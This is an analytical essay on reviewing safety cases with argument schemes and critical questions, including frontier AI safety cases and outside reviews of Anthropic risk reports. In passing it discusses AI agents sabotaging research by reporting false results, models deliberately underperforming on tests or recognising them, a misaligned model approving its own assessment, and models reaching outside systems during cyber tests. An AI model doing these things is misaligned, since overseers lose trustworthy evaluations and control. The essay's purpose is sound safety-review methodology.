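In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) describe two theories of what happens when a critic asks a critical question. According to the shifting burden theory, merely asking the question suspends the conclusion until the arguer answers. According to the backup evidence theory, the question has no effect until the critic supports it with evidence.

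Neither theory works for every question in a safety review. Under the shifting burden theory, a reviewer could stall any project by asking, without grounds, whether each engineer had lied. Under the backup evidence theory, a developer could ignore a question about whether test conditions were realistic, because the reviewer has never seen the laboratory and cannot prove that they weren't.

Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, solve this by treating critical questions as extra premises of different kinds. In the later version of their model, an argument can have:

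- **Ordinary premises**, which the arguer must support from the start.
- **Assumptions**, which hold until somebody questions them. The arguer must then support them.
- **Exceptions**, which count against the argument only once the critic has produced evidence for them.

In arguments from expert opinion, Gordon and colleagues class the expert's credibility and evidence as assumptions. They class the expert's unreliability and disagreement with other experts as exceptions, because it is easier to produce one example of unreliable behaviour than to prove that none exists. In general, they argue that the burden of proof should fall on whoever has better access to the evidence.

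In a safety review, the developer is usually the one who knows whether the assessor earned a bonus, and may have a second assessor's report that the reviewer has never seen. Reviewers can therefore reasonably treat "Did anyone else assess this and disagree?" as an assumption. This is consistent with the model, because Gordon and colleagues regard the choice as a policy matter that depends on the field.

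Reviewers also need to know how much evidence establishes an exception. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, illustrate two legal theories with a landlord who posts a letter to a tenant. The law presumes that the letter arrived, but the tenant claims that he checks the post every day and never received it. Under one theory, this testimony is enough to defeat the presumption, while under the other, the tenant must show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive.

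A better model for safety reviews is how criminal law handles self-defence, an example Gordon and colleagues use. The defendant must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defence. Similarly, if a reviewer finds even one report of the same valve jamming at another plant, the developer must show why the report doesn't apply.

The developer's answer also has to meet some standard. An arguer who is asked whether there are alternatives to a plan might reply, "I can't think of any." Godden and Walton hold that such an answer can restore the argument, and that the questioner must then show what is wrong with it. That is too lenient for a safety case. A developer who says "We could not think of any other hazards" is reporting a search that found nothing, so the reviewer should ask how thorough it was.

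### Recording a finding as major, minor or none

A reviewer can turn this distinction into a grading rule. A question is open if an ordinary premise has no support, if the developer has not adequately answered a question about an assumption, or if the developer has not dealt with evidence of an exception. The grades are then:

- **Major:** the question is open, and a bad answer would defeat the safety claim.
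- **Minor:** the question is open, but the safety claim would survive a bad answer.
- **None:** the question is not open.

Suppose a safety case for a lift says that an independent engineer inspected the brake and judged that it will hold a full load.

| Question | Kind | What the reviewer finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the engineer say this? | Ordinary premise | The engineer's report covers only 90% of a full load, but a sensor stops the lift from moving above 80% | Minor |
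| Is the engineer qualified to assess brakes? | Assumption | The developer supplies a current licence | None |
| What evidence did the engineer have? | Assumption | The engineer never tested the brake under load, and nor did anyone else | Major |
| Is the engineer dishonest? | Exception | Nobody has any evidence of dishonesty | None |
| Do other experts disagree? | Exception | A second engineer found oil on the brake lining, and the developer has not responded | Major |

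The reviewer should keep questions graded "none" in the record, because new evidence could reopen them. Each grade depends on the reviewer's judgment of what would happen if the answer were bad. When reviewers disagree about that, it is safer to record the finding as major until the developer resolves it.

### Greenwell and colleagues' 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues compiled their 2006 list of fallacies in safety arguments from five general catalogues, the longest with 107 entries. Two of the researchers had already reviewed three real safety cases. The group left out hasty generalisation because its definition covered most of the other fallacies. They also left out emotional appeals and deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments contain neither. The assumption about deception was too charitable, since BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many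 of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Circular definition; circular argument |
| Diversionary arguments | Verbose argument; irrelevant premise |
| Fallacious appeals | Appeals to novelty, money, common practice, and improper or anonymous authority; genetic fallacy; association fallacy |
| Mathematical fallacies | Insufficient sample size; unrepresentative sample; gambler's fallacy; faith in probability; pseudo-precision |
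| Unsupported assertions | Unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction; arguing from ignorance |
| Anecdotal arguments | False dichotomy; correlation implies causation; damning the alternatives; destroying the rule; destroying the exception |
| Omission of key evidence | Fallacious composition; fallacious division; oversimplification; ignoring available counter-evidence; omission of key evidence in general |
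| Linguistic fallacies | Vagueness; ambiguity; equivocation; vacuous explanation; suppressed quantification |

The categories mostly describe kinds of argument, so a reviewer who meets a statistical step can check it for mathematical fallacies without already suspecting one. This is close to choosing a scheme and asking its questions. Greenwell and colleagues do not link their entries to schemes, but many of them fit one quite well. The matches below are an interpretation:

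| Fallacy | Scheme | Question without a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Improper or anonymous authority | Expert opinion | Who is the expert, and is this their field? |
| Arguing from ignorance | Argument from ignorance | How thorough was the search? |
| Correlation implies causation | Correlation to cause | Could a third factor explain both? |
| Unjustified comparison | Analogy | Do the two cases differ in a way that matters? |
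| Fallacious composition | Functional decomposition | Could the parts interact hazardously? |
| Insufficient sample size | Validation testing | Is the testing statistically significant? |
| Unrepresentative sample | Validation testing | Do the test conditions reflect real use? |
| Oversimplification | Fault tree analysis | Does the model represent the real causes? |
| Ignoring available counter-evidence | Historical data | Does the source agree with other sources? |
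| False dichotomy | Practical reasoning | What other actions would achieve the goal? |

Nine entries have no obvious scheme: the two kinds of circular reasoning, the two diversionary arguments and the five linguistic fallacies. Walton likewise names equivocation, circular argument and irrelevance among the fallacies that don't seem to fit specific schemes. The gambler's fallacy and pseudo-precision are mainly numerical mistakes, which a reviewer can find by redoing the calculation.

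Critical questions can easily miss faults that span several steps. Suppose a developer writes that a fire alarm is reliable because it has never gone off without a fire, and that a reliable alarm will wake the residents. Each step might pass its questions, but "reliable" means "gives no false alarms" in the first step and "detects every fire" in the second. A circular argument can also run through a dozen boxes that each look well supported. A reviewer therefore needs to read the whole case twice more, once to check that key words keep their meaning and once to check that no claim supports itself.

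### A test of fallacy detectors

Researchers have trained software to detect fallacies, usually on collections of short texts that people have labelled with a type of fallacy or with "none". The software must identify whether an argument is fallacious and name the fallacy. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (September 2026) shows that these collections mainly test whether the software can name the fallacy.

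To show that it can judge an argument, a detector would have to accept a sound appeal to a climatologist and reject a similar appeal to a talk-show host. But two annotators examined 183 texts labelled "none" from four collections and found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore score well by treating every appeal to an expert as a fallacy.

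For each fallacious comment on a news article, the researchers had a language model write a "matched" argument with the same topic, scheme and a similar style, but which answered the critical question that the original had failed. A detector trained on the news comments wrongly flagged 58.9% of the matched arguments as fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the ordinary comments labelled "none".

The detector might have been reacting to machine-written text. As a control, the language model wrote a second argument for each comment, on the same topic but with a different scheme. For a comment that cites a talk-show host on climate change, the matched argument might cite a climatologist, and the control might generalise from a large set of temperature records. If machine writing were the cause, the detector should have given both arguments the original comment's label about equally often.

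Instead, it gave that label to the matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often. It gave the controls the original label only 0.4% of the time, and the fallacy label that corresponds to the scheme they used 85.9% of the time. The detector had learned to recognise schemes, and it labelled them fallacies whether or not the argument used them well.

Human checkers judged only 31 of a sample of 40 controls to be sound, compared with 67 of 72 matched arguments. The weaker controls don't affect the comparison much, since even a bad generalisation is not an appeal to authority. The researchers also found 13 sound arguments of the matched kind that people had written. The detector flagged seven of those (54%), compared with 19% of ordinary arguments that used none of the tracked schemes. That sample is small, but it rules out machine writing as the whole explanation.

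### Results for language models

The researchers repeated the test on three general-purpose language models that they had not trained for the task. They gave the models a list of eight fallacies and asked them to name one or answer "none".

| Detector | "None" comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Extra use of the original label for matched arguments, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
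| Trained detector | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

All three models also tended to mistake a scheme for its fallacy, though Qwen flagged matched arguments hardly more often than ordinary comments. The result reversed when the researchers asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, yes or no. Every model then flagged the matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments, by between 7.7 and 33.2 points. This may have been good judgement, since an ordinary comment can be a poor argument without committing any of the eight fallacies. Someone who uses a language model in a review should therefore avoid giving it a list of fallacies to choose from. Reasoning before answering might have improved the models' results, but the researchers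 did not allow it.

Mistaking schemes for fallacies would be a particular problem in safety cases, because nearly every sound step uses a scheme that has a matching fallacy. Take a case with 200 steps, of which 20 are faulty, and a detector that finds 16 of the faulty ones. If it wrongly flags 16.6% of the sound steps, about 35% of its warnings are right. If it wrongly flags 58.9%, only 13% are right, and the reviewer has to examine 122 warnings to find 16 faults. A tool that names the scheme correctly can therefore still be almost useless for judging the step. According to the study, however, 58.9% is not an estimate of how a detector would perform in practice, and the study did not test safety cases.

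### Software that looks for the answers

Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and John Lawrence found a similar weakness in 2023. They wrote a sound and a fallacious argument for each of seven schemes, and existing detectors struggled to tell the two apart. In 2025 they proposed a framework that adds the missing stage by combining a model that classifies arguments with one that answers critical questions. This framework is closer to what a human reviewer does, and a reviewer can see which answer led to the verdict. It requires labelled training material and, in a safety review, would also need access to the evidence, because the text of an argument seldom shows whether a test report is accurate.

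Yuan and colleagues took a different approach in 2016 and used formal logic. They proposed translating the text in a safety case diagram into a fixed vocabulary, which they based on an air traffic safety case. An argument that a system is safe because its two hardware parts are safe becomes:

isSafe(part 1) ∧ isSafe(part 2) ⇒ isSafe(system)

The software would recognise this pattern and search for a premise that the parts do not interact. If it found none, it would report a fallacy of composition. For a faulty analogy, it would look for a premise that the differences between the two systems are minor. The method also covers improper authority, circular argument, misleading language and confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions.

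Such a program can check whether the developer has addressed a question, but not whether the answer is right. A developer who adds "the parts do not interact" passes the check even if the parts share a power supply. The method is better suited to finding circular arguments, because circularity depends only on how the claims connect, and a program can trace every chain in a large diagram. A fixed vocabulary also helps with equivocation, since "safe" and "reliable" become separate terms. However, someone has to translate each box into that vocabulary, and a careless translation could hide the ambiguity that the reviewer needs to find.

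Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adequately evaluate the method. They suggest running it on the safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues reviewed, to see whether it finds the same fallacies.

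## Reviewing a frontier AI safety argument step by step

Many published safety arguments for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are templates that researchers wrote to show what a developer could argue. AI companies also publish arguments about their own models. A reviewer can apply schemes and critical questions to both.

### Published forms of argument

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four categories. An inability argument holds that the model cannot cause the harm, even without safeguards. A control argument relies on restricting and monitoring the model. A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. A deference argument relies on the judgement of an AI adviser that the developer has reason to trust.

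Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute worked out an inability argument about cyberattacks in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and because developers at the time largely relied on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a similar argument from a list of dangerous capabilities that a model lacks, but did not claim that the argument would be sufficient or sound.

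Developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on this form of argument. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer in that position needs an argument from one of the other categories.

Buhl and colleagues sketched one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers and a judge picks the winner. The argument has four main claims:

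1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The second claim infers an underlying property from performance in training, so a reviewer should ask what else could explain the agent's success in debates. A persuasive but dishonest agent might also win if the judge misses its tricks. Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. However, they make a reviewer's work easier by requiring every non-deductive inference to have a "side-claim" that explains why the claims below are enough to support the one above. In most safety cases, reviewers have to write that premise themselves.

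### Arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that kept its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting its safety rules, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Outsiders can apply critical questions to the safety cases only if OpenAI publishes those cases.

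Anthropic publishes risk reports, which rate the chance of several kinds of catastrophe. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), covered all the company's models, including those that only its staff used. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from sabotage by the models as "very low but not negligible". It gave no numbers for these ratings, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in 100 or one in 10,000.

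The February report also concluded that Anthropic's development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test, because they kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial work. This is practical reasoning, and the ratings provide only one of its premises. A reviewer still has to ask how large the benefits are and whether Anthropic could achieve them with less risk.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the next report, published on 14 August, gave a worse safety verdict than February's. The August report covered the period up to 15 July.

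Both companies time their safety cases differently from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on frontier AI safety cases, points out that engineers traditionally begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. A case that begins just before release comes too late to influence the design. Critical questions about individual steps would not reveal this problem, because each step could be sound.

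### An inability argument in nine steps

Goemans and colleagues' template is complete enough for a full review. Its main claim is that deploying a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The claim could fail if, for example, the model helped a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. Evaluators test for this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They compare the model's results with those of people at each level.

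The table divides the argument into nine steps, from the evidence up to the main claim. The division and the scheme labels are an interpretation. The grades follow the earlier rule, so "major" means a question is still open and a bad answer would defeat the safety claim. Since a template has no test results, the grades assume that a developer supplies all the evidence the template requires and that the results are favourable.

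| Step | Scheme | Hardest question | The template's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent reviewers checked the tests, so the scores are right | Expert opinion | What did the reviewers examine? | A report on the testing and transcripts of individual runs | None |
| 2. Testers used the best known methods, so they did not underestimate the model | Ignorance | Could a better method exist? | Watch for new methods and set cautious thresholds | Major |
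| 3. The model scored low and testers did not underestimate it, so it cannot do the tasks in this set-up | Ignorance | How likely was the test to reveal the ability? | The same as for step 2 | Depends on step 2 |
| 4. It cannot do the tasks in any of the chosen set-ups, so it cannot do them | Example | Are the set-ups typical of how attackers would use it? | Experts support the choice | None |
| 5. Experts and experiments support the tasks and thresholds, so these are adequate | Expert opinion | Did the testers benefit from choosing tasks the model fails? | Outsiders validate the choice | None |
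| 6. The model scores below the threshold, so it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level in a real attack | Sign | How strongly do the scores go with real ability? | The tasks resemble real ones, but people in experiments may not behave like attackers | Major |
| 7. The model cannot help with the easiest known kinds of attack, so known kinds pose no unacceptable risk | Hazard avoidance | How complete is the list? | Use outside research, and ask the government about secret methods | Major |
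| 8. The developer will watch for new kinds of attack and respond, so these pose no unacceptable risk | Cause to effect | What could stop the response from working? | Harm may come too fast, and developers have reasons not to withdraw a model | Major |
| 9. Neither known nor new kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk, so there is no unacceptable cyber risk | Deductive, as written | Do two acceptable risks add up to an acceptable one? | In a similar example, it presumes so | Major |

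Step 2 of the template lists two reasons why testers might underestimate a model: they did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed. There is no evidence for the assumption that these are the only reasons. Diligent testers can also miss an ability because nobody has yet invented the method that would reveal it. A cautious threshold would hardly allow for a gain as large as Project Naptime's on hacking tasks, described earlier.

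Goemans and colleagues warn at step 6 that combined scores may not capture real ability. Suppose apprentices find the weakness in half of the practice systems and can exploit it in half. If these successes are independent, they complete both stages on 25% of systems. A non-expert with the model might manage 45% at each stage, below both thresholds. But if those successes always fall on the same systems, the non-expert completes both stages on 45% of systems, far more than the apprentices.

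Step 7 depends on the idea that if a model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference works fairly well for people, who usually learn easy skills first. It is less reliable for AI models, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

The list of attacks also omits two risks that Goemans and colleagues leave to further research. A model might help apprentices carry out ten times as many attacks without making anyone more skilled, or it might attack somebody by itself. Goemans and colleagues called autonomous attacks speculative in 2024, but Claude models have since broken into real systems during Anthropic's tests.

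Step 9 can fail even though every attack is either of a known kind or a new one, because two risks that are each acceptable can add up to one that isn't. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a major attack is 1% a year, and known and new kinds each contribute 0.8%. The total is then about 1.6%. The developer can repair this step by setting a limit for the total and dividing it between the two kinds.

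The five major findings do not make the template a bad one, since Goemans and colleagues say that it does not guarantee safety and had already listed most of these weaknesses as defeaters or research topics. That list also makes the review a poor test of the critical questions, because anyone who reads the template learns where to look. The doubts about future testing methods and uneven abilities came more from the questions.

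### METR's objections to the February report

Anthropic's reports offer a better comparison, because outsiders have criticised them without working from a list of critical questions. METR reviewed the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The table pairs METR's objections, including a later one about the August report, with critical questions from the schemes.

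| Objection | Question that would prompt it | What a reviewer needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The survey was too small | Is the sample large enough? | The number of people surveyed |
| The framing and the coarse answer options made the results less informative | What exactly did the staff assert? | The questionnaire |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Did the staff really say this? | The individual answers |
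| People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them | How often has this kind of judgement been right? | Research on similar surveys |
| AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automates it | How complete is the list of hazards? | Knowledge of how AI research works |
| August's "not yet" twice as fast told readers too little | Does the rate really fit the stated category? | The private version of the report |

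If all 16 staff had said that the model could not do the work, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of staff who disagree would be 17%. With only 15 answers it would be 18%, so the miscounted answer barely changes the statistics and matters more as a sign of how carefully Anthropic checked its evidence.

A larger survey would answer METR's first objection but not its fourth. If people misjudge how much AI helps them, surveying 1,000 of them would measure their belief more precisely but wouldn't correct the error. METR could make this objection confidently because of its own trial with programmers, described earlier.

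The objection about partial automation is the most serious because it concerns the structure of the argument. Anthropic argued that the model was far from able to replace researchers entirely. But if the danger is rapid progress in AI, a model that does half of the work could also contribute to it. Asking whether the hazard list is complete can lead a reviewer to this objection, but one who knew little about AI research might accept "full automation" as the only hazard.

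METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A reviewer should therefore record separately whether an argument supports its conclusion and whether the conclusion seems true.

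METR's second reason is itself an argument from ignorance. It has some force, since many people used Opus 4.6 and some would have announced such a success. It is weaker for companies that would rather keep the advantage secret.

### The "factor of 2" in August

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the total speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than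 "less than two".

METR was right about this. "Not yet" implies that the question is settled, but it is still open. If the error in an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is at least 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce this chance, but even a central estimate of 1.8 would leave it at 25%.

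A reader of the public report could have asked how far below two the figure was and how certain Anthropic was about it. Yuan and Kelly's scheme for historical data includes almost the same question, asking whether a rate belongs in its stated category. But only someone with access to the private version could learn that the figure was 1.97.

The wording of Anthropic's policy suggests another question, which needs no inside data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions of the threshold for dramatic acceleration:

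- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because of the words "or expects", a speed-up of less than two in July was not enough to show that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic also had to say what it expected next. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold and that it based this on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones.

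METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, but still agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. This finding is therefore major for the claim that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, but minor for the claim that a catastrophe was unlikely.

Specialist knowledge sometimes resolves an apparent contradiction. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, whereas METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A reviewer without that knowledge might mistakenly conclude that one of the figures must be wrong.

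Cotra shows how they could both be right. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Suppose that this improvement depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, C:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C)

If C is unchanged, L must rise by a factor of four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. This makes the poll result less surprising, though METR still treated the polls as very loose evidence.

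### What the questions can and cannot uncover

A critical question could have prompted each of the six objections in the table, but the published report would seldom have been enough to confirm them. Only the objection about sample size can be confirmed with a number alone. The others require internal documents, earlier research or knowledge of the field. Hindsight also makes it easy to match objections to critical questions, as it did with the Nimrod.

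The missing bioweapon filters show even more clearly that a review can depend on inside data. The February report listed real-time filters among Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the company revealed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A reviewer who asks what could interfere with a safeguard would want to know which conversations bypass the filters, but outsiders could have learned this only from Anthropic.

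Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The many embarrassing details make this assumption more believable, since a company that wanted to hide its mistakes would probably not have published so many. But the assumption is still an inference from what Anthropic chose to disclose.

Terms of access also affect what readers can infer from a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the review appeared without redactions. Readers who see only favourable reviews under such terms should ask whether the company blocked any others. METR's later work on acceleration had better terms and far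 more data, but it too relied on records and interviews, because METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

### The schemes that dominate

Goemans and colleagues' template relies heavily on arguments from ignorance. Steps 2 and 3 are openly arguments of this kind, and step 7 contains another, because it depends on nobody having found a more worrying kind of attack. Most of the template's side-claims are that a list is complete, whether of attacks, test set-ups or reasons for a misleading score. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

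Expert opinion comes next. Experts help to choose the attacks, tests, thresholds and set-ups, so even the steps that look like measurements depend on their judgement. Safety arguments may be coming to rely on that judgement more. Axios quotes Anthropic as less confident about an unreleased model called Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability. If every new model gets nearly full marks, a developer can't use the score to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and has to rely more on surveys, interviews and staff judgement.

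The risk reports add two schemes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models and its tests of their alignment. The first sub-claim extends a conclusion about earlier models to new ones, and the four together form an argument from diverse evidence.

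Yuan and Kelly's one question for diverse evidence is whether the items are independent, and it is the right question here. Suppose a reviewer is initially 50% confident that hidden misalignment exists, and each of the four sub-claims divides the odds by three. If the sub-claims are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of 1.2%. If all four depend on the same kind of test, they count as one, and the probability falls only to 25%.

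Anthropic's tests of current models and its good experience with earlier ones could share a weakness. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the test results could be misleading, and so could the experience with earlier models, to the extent that it comes from similar tests.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This resembles expert opinion, but Anthropic is assessing Claude models, so the trustworthiness question is unusually difficult. A reviewer can use any specific fault Claude points out, because people can check it, but Claude's approval should count for little, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

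### Whether presumptive arguments are enough

Some people would say frontier AI developers have nothing better than presumptive reasoning. Nobody can prove from a model's billions of parameters how it will behave. Goemans and colleagues state the risk limit in words, "no unacceptable risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. They argue that an explicit but imperfect safety case is still better than the unstated reasoning it replaces, because people can see exactly where they disagree.

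The objection is that withdrawing a presumptive conclusion after a catastrophe is too late. Withdrawal works for an insulin pump, which the maker can recall after a near miss, but not for a model whose weights are public, because others can keep copying it.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is that at least one fails. If each of the template's nine steps has an independent 95% chance of holding, all nine hold only 63% of the time. At 99% each, all nine hold 91% of the time. Reaching 99.9% overall would require about 99.99% for each step. These figures are not the probability that the model is safe, because the main claim can still be true when a step fails, as METR found with the February report. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats claims as simply true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities to them and carrying these through the argument.

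David Dalrymple and colleagues want to go further and build AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". Such a guarantee would remove many of the doubtful inferences. But like the proof about the insulin pump's code, it would depend on premises about the world outside the mathematics. No such guarantee exists yet for the models companies are releasing.

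The defenders of presumptive reasoning are right about which arguments are available today, but those arguments may not be good enough for every decision. A developer can choose an action to fit the strength of its argument. Step 8 of the template, for example, relies on the developer being able to take the model offline in an emergency. The argument could therefore support a limited release on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still switch the model off, without supporting publication of the weights.

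## What reviews with critical questions have been shown to find

Passing a review makes a safety case more trustworthy only if the review would probably have found any flaws. There is good evidence that safety cases contain flaws, and some evidence about how many of them reviewers find. But nobody appears to have published a trial testing whether reviewers who use critical questions find more flaws than reviewers who don't.

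### Two reviewers and 45 flaws

Before Greenwell and colleagues compiled their list of fallacies, two of them separately read three industrial safety cases and marked any reasoning that looked faulty, then met to agree on which marks were right. The cases concerned reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, the Swiss store for radioactive waste, and a plan to manage European airspace as a whole.

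| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A found | Reviewer B found | Both found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

This is decent evidence that safety cases contain flawed arguments, although both airspace cases were preliminary and the reviewers expected to find fallacies. They chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, so we can learn little from the results about flaws that only a specialist would notice.

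Each reviewer found about 60% of the 45 flaws. The true detection rate was probably lower, because the 45 don't include flaws that both reviewers missed. Capture-recapture, described earlier, can estimate how many they missed. In the first case, A found 4 of B's 18 flaws, so the estimated total is 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68, of which the reviewers missed about 39.

That estimate is too high. The safety case repeated one faulty inference, which accounted for 15 of the 29 flaws. B marked all 15, but A marked four and then chose to ignore the rest, which made the overlap look small. If A had marked them all, A's total would have been 26, 15 of them also marked by B, and the estimate would have been 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31.

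The lower estimate isn't reassuring either, because it depends entirely on the repeated inference. If that inference is excluded, A found 11 flaws and B found three, with none in common. The formula would then divide by zero, so these results can't show how many other flaws the case contained.

Neither reviewer used critical questions; both relied on what they knew about fallacies from philosophy. Reviewer A had more training in logic and argumentation and found more kinds of flaw in the first case. This may mean that training helps, but a comparison of two people is weak evidence. In a 2005 report, Greenwell and colleagues demonstrated their list on the same three cases. This shows that the list can describe flaws they already knew about, but it doesn't show whether the list helps anyone find new ones.

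The researchers planned to test whether the list helped students and professional engineers mark which safety arguments were fallacious, by comparing participants who had it with a control group. They may have run these trials but do not appear to have published results.

### Evidence from a review tool and from software inspection

A prototype tool from 2015 takes reviewers through a structured dialogue, as Yuan and Kelly had proposed, in which one side puts forward parts of a safety argument and the other questions them. The developers concluded from evaluations with users that the approach was useful. However, people can find a tool useful without detecting more flaws, and the developers later acknowledged that the quality of a review still depends largely on the reviewers' expertise.

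Software engineers have tested more closely whether written prompts help reviewers. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili had 48 graduate students look for faults in software requirements. Some had no aid, some a general checklist, and some "scenarios", which are instructions for finding one class of fault. The students with scenarios found roughly 35% more faults than the others, while those with a checklist did no better than those with no aid. Later repetitions of the experiment gave mixed results.

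Critical questions are as short as checklist items but as specific as scenarios, so the experiment gives a reason to compare them with a general checklist as well as with reviewing without any aid.

### Language models as reviewers

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) reported an early test of whether a language model could find defeaters. They gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety arguments, one at a time, and asked for every defeater it could find. One argument was about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other was about a drone's battery. Human analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17 (14%).

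The model tended to miss defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. For example, one claim relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal, and the model missed the analysts' question about whether that was the right signal to monitor. The review procedure might help here because it requires someone to write out unstated premises before asking any questions.

The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters for the drone that the analysts had not recorded, including repeatedly dodging birds. But Gohar and Lutz did not count false alarms, and a model that raised hundreds of doubts about every claim would also match most of the known defeaters. They do mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints.

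*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a trial in which eight practitioners used a similar system while developing safety arguments. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their arguments. Some of the rest may have repeated doubts the practitioners already had, rather than being false alarms. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found 30%, which would leave 47% that both found. On those figures, the model increased the number of defeaters by 43% over what people found (30/70).

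A second human reviewer can also find many flaws that the first missed. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, A found 27 flaws, and B's review raised the total to 45, an increase of 67%. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but anyone testing a model or a list of questions should compare it with adding another reviewer.

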